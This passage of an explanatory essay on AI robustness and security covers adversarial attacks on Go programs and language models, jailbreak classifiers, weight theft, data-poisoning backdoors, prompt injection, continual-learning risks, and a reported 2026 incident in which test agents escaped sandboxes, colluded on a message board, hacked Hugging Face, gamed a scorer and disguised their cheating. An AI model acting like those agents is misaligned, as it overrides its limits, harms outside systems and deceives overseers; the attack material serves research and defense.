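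A helper that supplies the training signal can't be isolated in this way, but developers can reduce how strongly training optimizes against it. They can start with a model that imitates people and choose the best of a limited number of its answers. This exploits the reward model less than an unlimited search would, as the example with 1,000 answers shows, though imitation alone won't take a system much beyond human ability.

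Developers can also update the reward model with new human ratings after a period of training, return the main system to an earlier saved version, and train it again. The reward model then only needs to avoid being fooled repeatedly in the same way, and the main system doesn't keep what it learned from exploiting the old reward model. If the old and new reward models lead to very different systems, that is also a warning that one of them had an exploitable error. This method requires repeated training, which companies in a race may not want to pay for.

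FAR AI considers fault-tolerant alignment highly neglected and plausibly tractable, whereas robustness research is crowded and has progressed slowly. The case for fault tolerance was mostly conceptual in 2023, but the approach doesn't depend on a breakthrough in robustness that a decade of work had failed to produce. It would still need some small, trusted component to be robust.

### Superhuman Go programs

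Either approach would be less necessary if systems became robust simply by becoming more capable. The board game Go is a good place to look for this, because the best programs play far better than any human, each player has a limited choice of moves, and learning to play means learning to withstand an opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, they produced an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even amateurs could beat this opponent, but it defeated KataGo by leading it into blunders. Human experts later copied its strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

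Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made examples of the losing positions to its training. The researchers themselves put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. They also trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. All three lost to newly trained opponents:

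| Defence | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different opponents, so they don't show the effect of search alone. The hand-made examples completely stopped the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won up to 92% of games, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence had used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat.

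These percentages make defending look harder than it was, because most of a Go program's training goes into learning to play well. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. KataGo learned to handle the positions it had practised but failed on variations that a human would find no harder. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that the difficulty is defending against new ones. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the gaps.

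These results show that superhuman average performance is not enough to make a system robust, even where robustness should be relatively easy to achieve. Go programs differ from language models, though, and losing a game is not a catastrophe.

### What extra computing power buys

Language models allow a more systematic test, because researchers can compare models that differ mainly in size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), mostly on simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. The study counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes wouldn't look like a lack of robustness.

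Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack, and on a task of comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computing power it takes to break a model, also reports that the benefit of size varies with the attack.

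Training on attacked examples worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power. They also generalised better to somewhat different attacks, though no model reliably resisted an attack that differed more from those in its training.

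Attackers can respond by spending more as well. If *D* is the computing power spent on defensive training and *A* is what an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, the results on spam roughly follow

*A* = *k* × *Dˢ*

for a model of a given size. Howe and colleagues found that *s* was below 1 for every size they studied, so if both sides double their spending, the attacker succeeds more often. With an *s* of 0.8, for example, increasing the defence 1,024-fold raises the attacker's cost only 256-fold. But *k* was higher for larger models. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually cost more than defending it.

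That is still some way off. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk on these experiments, one of the researchers said that defenders had to use orders of magnitude more computing power than attackers. He also said that frontier developers can afford far more computing power than FAR AI could, and encouraged them to train against attacks on a larger scale. The comparison is partly unfair to defenders, since they train a model once, while the attacker in the experiments has to use more computing power for each new input. But a real attacker may need only one success, and a larger model is usually worth more to exploit.

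Companies may also hesitate if robustness makes their products worse in other ways. In image recognition, FAR AI reports that a leading method with provable protection got 84% of ordinary images right, while the best unprotected model got 91%. Howe and colleagues, however, found that on their tasks, accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved during defensive training. Whether companies will make their products robust on their own initiative depends partly on which result is more typical of those products.

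### Thinking for longer as a defence

A model can also use more computing power on an answer by reasoning for longer. OpenAI researchers tested this on two early reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks without any training against those attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, but there were important exceptions, and reasoning models also had some new weaknesses.

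The Go programs, which use extra computation to search further ahead, provide an earlier and more extreme test. One opponent of the nine-round defence won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and only 4% at 4,096. But the original opponent developed by Wang and colleagues still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, thousands of times more than it needs to be superhuman. More computation seems to help when a system can evaluate the situation well enough to detect its mistake, and much less when it repeatedly misjudges the situation.

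### Would a superintelligent system be fooled?

These failures may not matter for very advanced AI. Today's failures often look like incompetence, and FAR AI finds it plausible that a system that truly understood the world would not make them. It takes the failures as some evidence that transformative AI is further away. But it also points out that intelligent people can still be manipulated, sometimes into giving everything they own to a cult.

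The objection also overlooks that, in the argument about helpers, the superintelligent system is the attacker and the reward model or monitor is what it fools. If the system becomes more capable faster than its helpers do, its own resistance to trickery doesn't protect them. The objection would succeed if the helpers were equally capable and robust, but developers would first have to align them by some other means.

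Attackers will also have better AI, but that doesn't guarantee them a permanent advantage. FAR AI gives cryptography as a hopeful precedent. People broke one another's ciphers for centuries, and a standard that the US government introduced in the 1970s was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny since. But cryptographers can state precisely what a cipher has to do, and nobody has managed to do that for a helpful assistant.

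Robustness could make a misaligned AI system harder to control. While AI systems remain easy to trick, overseers may be able to get one to reveal something it is hiding. A fully robust system would resist their tricks along with everyone else's. This is a real drawback, but it probably isn't a good reason to avoid robustness research, because leaving systems easy to trick would also let criminals and other AI systems exploit them.

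### Why published defences failed later tests

A low success rate for attacks can mean that a defence is strong or that the test was weak. In image recognition, most of the improvised defences published over a decade turned out to be flawed, according to Schwinn and colleagues. Later testers often broke them with standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published. Many of the defences worked only because the attacks used in testing were designed without knowledge of how they operated, so they failed once an attacker adapted to them.

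Researchers developed simple checks for such mistakes. An attack should succeed more often with more computing power, and an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, because they can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If a defence appears to withstand unlimited changes, the test is faulty.

These checks are harder to apply to language models. In early 2025, automated attacks on them were still less effective than skilled people and often failed even against undefended models, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Defining a successful attack is also harder, because people disagree about which answers are harmful, while they can easily agree that an image classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog. Many studies use another language model to judge the answers, and some of these judges have done only slightly better than guessing. Benchmarks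 also combine very different harms. A model may reproduce copyrighted text because its developer never tried to prevent it, in which case the benchmark counts a design choice as a lack of robustness.

Schwinn and colleagues therefore call for simpler, reproducible and more measurable objectives. They want researchers to test one type of harm at a time and work on well-defined parts of the problem. They also want researchers to use open models that others can examine, instead of competing to break commercial products that may change from week to week, and they call for shared leaderboards and standard benchmarks.

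This would make it easier to tell whether a defence works, but a measurable problem isn't necessarily the right one to study. For years, image researchers usually measured resistance to tiny changes in pixels, which FAR AI considers a poor stand-in for the attacks that matter most. Simple benchmarks seem most useful for ruling out defences that don't work. Before relying on a defence that passes, developers still need people to attack the complete system in ways its designers didn't plan for.

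### Safeguards against misuse

Developers can protect a model from misuse by adding classifiers that check its inputs and outputs, even if the model itself isn't robust. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a system. Anthropic's researchers listed allowed kinds of content and forbidden ones, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, then had a language model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them.

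In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the model protected by classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 16 tries against the protected model. In practice, attempts resemble one another, and a company can close an account that keeps triggering its classifiers.

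Anthropic also invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The safeguard could therefore be defeated, but doing so took a lot of effort. This result is more informative than the 4.4% figure because the participants could adapt to the defence.

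A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all conversations with classifiers that need little compute and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more. It needs a fortieth of the compute of an earlier version that ran the second classifier on every conversation. The new system refused about 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that false refusals and compute requirements need not prevent companies from using strong classifiers.

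UK AISI provides an outside check on safeguards by measuring how much effort its own experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Seven hours would discourage a casual user but not a determined group, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. Classifiers also offer no protection if an attacker steals the model and runs it without them.

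The gains came from work aimed specifically at safeguards. Companies paid for much of that work because a serious misuse scandal could damage their business, which weakens the case for outside researchers to build more classifiers for the same products. The case for independent testing still holds, since a company has less reason than outside researchers to publicise the failures of its own safeguards.

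### Is misuse a distraction?

Some researchers who worry mainly about AI escaping human control think that preventing misuse through a company's service is a poor use of safety researchers' time. They argue that cybercrime and manipulation on a catastrophic scale would probably take huge numbers of requests, so society would notice and restrict access before the damage became extreme. Companies could also remove dangerous biology from a model's training data. And AI systems acting on their own could pursue a harmful plan for months, a different and perhaps larger danger than a person asking a model for help.

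These points are stronger for crimes that need many requests than for biological weapons, where a few good answers might matter. Supporters of the work also don't have to show that it is the most valuable research. One supporter suggested that adversarial robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety, which would still be a substantial amount as the field grows.

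FAR AI worries mainly that a powerful system could exploit the helpers meant to align it, and doesn't expect a catastrophe to follow directly from someone tricking an AI system. Making a chatbot refuse more jailbreaks does little to address that main worry. Research on misuse can still help if it produces classifiers that hold up under constant attack, because developers could use similar ones to check the actions of their own AI systems. A classifier that works only because users haven't yet found its flaws would be much less useful, since training may search for them far more persistently than any user.

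## Computer security for AI systems

Classifiers and many other safety measures no longer prevent misuse once someone has stolen the model, so they depend on security, the protection of a system against an adversary.

Safety means avoiding harm from any cause, and it only partly overlaps with security. A car that skids on ice is unsafe even though nobody attacked it, and a rival who copies a carmaker's price list breaches security without endangering anyone. The two fields overlap when a successful attack would hurt people, such as one that takes over a car's brakes through its internet connection.

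AI developers need security that holds against their own models as well as outsiders, because the system they are building can itself be an adversary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses monitoring to detect worrying behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security to limit what a system can reach or affect.

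### Stealing the weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the parameters adjusted during training. Someone who steals them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this with models whose weights Meta had published. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they reduced the largest model's refusal rate to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, and the model remained about as capable as before.

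Those models are old, but refusal training still has the same weakness if it only teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead try to leave the knowledge out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for fairly small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Filtering is also less promising against cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge they require is ordinary programming knowledge.

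Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels by the attackers that each level should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
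| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company, so it did not claim to meet RAND's two highest security levels.

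One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, this makes them slow to copy. If they take up one terabyte and outgoing traffic can't exceed 100 kilobytes a second, copying them takes about 116 days, and staff may notice during that time.

### Planting training data

Language models learn from text collected across the internet, and anyone can add to that text. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material that teaches the model unwanted behaviour. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a phrase chosen by the attacker appears.

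Researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but with 100 the attack didn't work reliably.

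The largest model in the experiment was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but it was still vulnerable to 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training text. Collecting more data therefore offered no protection. People had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, in which case a larger training set would have diluted the poison.

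Gibberish is a fairly harmless output, and the experiment didn't show that 250 documents could make a much larger model leak secrets or sabotage code. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. The experiment is good evidence that small amounts of text can affect a model's behavior, but much weaker evidence about how easily someone could plant a dangerous backdoor in a current product.

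Checking training material is useful even when there is no attacker. A badly built training task can reward a model for cheating, and an inspection for sabotage may also find that mistake.

### Redirecting an agent through what it reads

To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only has to put instructions where an AI agent will read them, and doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data. Conventional software can often keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and has to work out which parts to obey.

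Anthropic's tests of its browser agent show that defenses against prompt injection have improved but still sometimes fail. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protections and 11.2% with them. Three months later, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer protections. The tests differed, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, and Anthropic still considered 1% a meaningful risk. If an agent encounters 100 attacks and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

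The damage from hidden instructions depends on what the agent is allowed to do. They can make a summarising tool write a false summary, but they could make an agent with access to a bank account send money. Developers can therefore limit the harm without detecting every attack, by withholding permissions or by separating trusted parts of the system from untrusted ones.

### Shielding outsiders from an agent under test

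Containment protects other people's systems from the developer's own, the reverse of the usual security task. To learn whether an agent can break into computers, testers have to let it try. They usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world.

In July 2026, sandboxes at OpenAI failed to contain AI agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of several models' hacking ability, run with fewer safeguards than the company's products have. During the tests, agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

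OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR published the investigation as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, summarised the results in a post with the same title. He reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

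The investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the expected answers by cheating, but many wrongly believed that the scorer would reject these answers. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores. Agents tried to disguise their cheating in the test's records, although Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

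METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI restricted their work to the events of 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). They did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the breach or OpenAI's planned remedies. Most of the evidence on those matters comes from OpenAI, the company responsible.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI also thinks the agents began cooperating without approval because they generalised from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

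The test made this worse because it gave agents no good way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant it was.

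In September, a different research model got limited internet access during training through a gap in OpenAI's network configuration, and it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Querying a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company, but the model got past restrictions that OpenAI had tightened only weeks earlier.

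### Misconfiguration and misalignment

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the July breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The known causes and remedies support this:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors and product safeguards didn't cover the July test | Configuration | Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
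| The sandbox had flaws nobody knew about | Containment | Stronger isolation and continual attempts to break it |
| Staff didn't pass on early signs | Organisation | Rules on who must respond and who can stop a run |
| Agents cheated and persisted with impossible tasks | Alignment | Rewards for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely |
| Agents acted on other agents' instructions | Alignment | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
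| The network had a gap in September | Configuration | An 11-day stop |

The September incident was the clearest case of misconfiguration. In the July incident, the sandbox had flaws, but OpenAI also had working safeguards that it hadn't switched on. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. The monitors might take longer to detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

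The same applies to a result from a test OpenAI built after the incident, which measures how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Reducing each agent's chance of starting an attack would matter a great deal when there are many agents. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of starting an attack on an outside system. If the chances are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one agent will start an attack. Others can then join in through a message board. Cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold reduces the chance of at least one attack to about 1.2%.

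Better alignment would have made nearly all the other failures matter less, because a hole in a sandbox is harmless until an agent uses it. Some agents recognised the attack as unethical, refused to take part and left the message board, but they couldn't stop the other agents.

Other agents hesitated. One recognised that the attack would cause unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from a fellow agent rather than a criminal. Training agents to recognise who has the authority to instruct them would help in both cases.

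OpenAI can't yet depend on alignment during training, when the model is still changing. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring at this stage, and more on alignment once a model has wider access. It also concludes that the July incident was a reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models attack the containment to look for weaknesses.

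Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security, and the stricter standards delayed OpenAI's research. Companies have an obvious interest in protecting their own weights, but they tend to underinvest in protecting bystanders, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's tests. Much of what was missing in July was the use of existing methods, and more research alone wouldn't have fixed that.

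### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases come from industries where failures kill people. A developer who writes one has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, not just list completed tests.

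In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

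The proposed case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures for each. For alignment training, developers would repair tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. For containment, they would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service a model could touch, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. For monitoring, they would use a live system that catches as much misbehaviour as possible, alerts a person and can automatically pause the run.

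One recommendation that connects alignment with monitoring is that the automatic graders that set a model's reward shouldn't have access to its chain of thought. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out while behaving just as badly, and the monitors would lose their best source of evidence.

A safety case that covers all three areas depends less on any one of them, but a model clever enough to get past containment may also be able to evade the monitors. A good safety case would therefore need evidence of how often each safeguard fails and whether they fail together.

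OpenAI also wants people to challenge the argument, and *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜淑情, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. OpenAI has to be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new vulnerability. After a serious incident, it would publish its findings.

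The procedure seems well suited to July's organisational failures, because an ignored alert would stop the training run and a named leader would be responsible. But the reviewers with a veto all work for a company that loses money when it delays a model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be a huge improvement.

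OpenAI added some outside scrutiny in November by signing agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo can report an unfavourable finding, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, so readers may have to accept part of the argument without seeing the evidence for it.

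METR wants independent investigators to also examine the causes of incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the causes. The July investigators did not have the time or permission to answer those questions, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

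OpenAI later proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability level. The criteria at the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the requirement.

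### Is there no safety without security?

Weak security can cancel out good safety work on models that are dangerous once someone removes their safeguards. A model that can do little harm even without safeguards is safe enough to release publicly, so nobody needs to guard its weights. The slogan "no safety without security" is therefore too broad, because it fits only the first kind of model.

Suppose such a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe while its developer controls it, and a 10% chance if someone steals it. If the chance of theft is 20%, the overall risk is 2.8%. Making the developer's safeguards ten times as effective reduces this to about 2.1%. Halving the chance of theft instead reduces it to 1.9%. In this example, further work on safeguards achieves little until the weights are harder to steal.

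Even a well-aligned AI agent needs computer security. It might not exploit any flaw in its sandbox, but someone who steals its weights can train it to behave differently. Keeping a dangerous model aligned therefore requires protecting it from people who have a reason to change it.

But security doesn't affect what a system aims at. For example, OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in internal tests, the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A stronger sandbox could have limited the consequences during testing, but it would not have made the model fit to release to customers, who want it to act on their real files and accounts.

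Good security protects reckless developers as well as careful ones. A careful company that is ahead of its rivals has room to slow down, because they can't simply take its model. A reckless company can use the same protection to keep its lead while neglecting safety. Protecting the reckless company's weights still has some value, since theft would give more people access to the same dangerous model, but it doesn't restrain the company itself. That requires outside scrutiny, which is harder to arrange when a company keeps most of its work secret.

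Research on finding security flaws has a more direct drawback, because attackers can use the same methods. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It warns that many other developers' models, some of them freely available, will soon have hacking abilities comparable to those its agents had in July. The July test was meant to measure a dangerous ability so that OpenAI could choose suitable safeguards, but it ended with an attack on a real company.

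Whether a newly discovered flaw helps defenders or attackers more depends largely on who can fix it and how soon. If researchers tell a software maker privately, the maker can release a fix before most attackers learn of the flaw. A company that installs fixes slowly benefits less and may be more exposed once the details are public. If a model's weights have been stolen or openly published, the developer can't force a fix, because anyone with a copy can keep using the old version.

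## Systems that keep learning after release

A developer that finds a fault in a released model usually trains a new version, tests it and replaces the old one. The model's weights stay the same between releases, however many people use it, while a system with continual learning also changes during that time.

An office assistant that has to remember how a firm numbers its invoices could write the rule in a file and read it before each task, or a clerk's correction could change its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) counts only the change to the weights as continual learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, counts both. The difference between the two methods matters most when the system learns something bad,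 because anyone can delete a wrong rule from a file, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one unwanted lesson from a network's weights.

Updates also differ in how far they can change the system. They are bounded if they can't take it arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. A two-page limit on the assistant's file bounds its updates, while a model that retrains all its weights every night, with no limit on the total change, has unbounded updates. The LessWrong post describes both distinctions as matters of degree and unbounded changes that nobody can read as the most dangerous kind.

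### What safety would gain

The simplest benefit is that developers can correct misbehaviour faster. If a frozen model misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer can add a warning to the instructions the model reads before each conversation, or wait for the next version. A system that learns after release could get corrective training immediately, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests this might be the more robust fix. The post adds that methods good at teaching new skills after release may not be good at teaching better behaviour.

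Laws and norms also change. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she gave in 2025 and 2026, Chan uses the example of self-driving cars that learn the traffic laws of 2025 and are still on the road in 2030. By then, a car that obeys the old laws perfectly could be dangerous.

A system that remembers also makes better use of its supervisor's time. In the model by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, agents can ask their mentor for help less and less often only because they keep the earlier answers. Suppose an assistant meets 50 unclear cases a day, drawn from 200 recurring kinds. Its supervisor has to answer 50 questions every day if the assistant forgets the answers, but only 200 in total if it remembers them. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that an AI overseer could keep learning too, and so correct biases that the agent had begun to exploit.

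These benefits don't require changing weights. A frozen model can look up the current traffic laws, and a file can hold 200 answers. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom the post quotes, argues that notes would not be enough for an AI inventing whole new fields of knowledge, because it could not handle so much unfamiliar, interconnected material as text. That is a reason to want weight updates for difficult research, but most of the safety benefits above are much less demanding. Readable notes also let a monitor check what the system has learned as well as what it does.

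### How a system's aims could change

Before release, developers choose what a model practises, so they can remove tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, a system that keeps learning learns from whatever its job rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. It cites an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding signs that an AI had written the work.

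An assistant could change in this way even if every user behaved reasonably. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. The assistant refuses a request about a security flaw, the user explains that she is a security tester, and she is happy when it then helps. If 990 of every 1,000 users who object to a refusal are honest, a system trained on satisfaction will learn to give in to objections, because doing so pleases those 990 people, even though it also helps ten criminals.

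A system may also change its goals by thinking about them. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it can't be fully both, and may decide that one goal always comes first. Richard Ngo describes a broader version of this, called value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler one. People do this when they begin with ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. The result may be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone who could suffer.

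Models can already reason about their goals, but until recently their conclusions disappeared when the conversation ended. A continual learner could save them. The post argues that such reflection is likely partly because developers encourage it. Anthropic, for example, writes in its published principles for its Claude models that it hopes Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. Critics can reply that an agent needs to question its methods, not its goals. The post argues that working out how to reach a goal often means asking whether some smaller goal is worth pursuing, so agents will have the habit of questioning goals anyway. It notes that it is less clear whether the habit would extend to an agent's highest goals, and that several researchers disagree with its view. No experiment has settled the matter yet.

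Changed values could also spread. If many copies of a model share one memory, what one copy writes can influence all the others. The post reports Alex Mallen's argument that values favouring long-term influence would spread especially well, because a copy that has them has a reason to pass them on, unlike a copy that merely writes sloppy code. Some chatbot personas already spread indirectly by persuading users to post text that recreates them elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents recruited one another using only a message board, and a permanent shared memory would let such influence outlast a single test.

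Storing what an agent learns as text is not always safer. If everything it has learned is in a few files, the agent can copy itself by copying them, without stealing any weights. Shared memories that people can't read are still the greater concern in the post.

The three processes could reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its job, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and save the principle where other copies will find it. Bounded updates would limit this feedback, and the post suggests that training a model's character more thoroughly, perhaps with a small daily refresher, might make the feedback less likely to start.

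### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers can currently make safety training one of the last changes to a model and then test the result. The LessWrong post calls this the last-mover advantage. If the model keeps learning after release, that learning can undo the safety training.

The first problem is that continual learners are harder to test. Automated tools can run a new model through thousands of scenarios, but after six months of work a continual learner will have six months of memories, and its behaviour may depend on them. Testers could invent a memory of the same size, but they would find it much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up when each decision depends on what the system learned from earlier ones.

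Filtering the training data would also protect less. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted further training on biological-weapons text, but a system designed to learn efficiently from its users might acquire the missing knowledge after release. An attacker could supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time, so that no filter was ever applied to all the pieces together. If the system stores what it learns as text, a developer can at least filter that text as well as the system's inputs.

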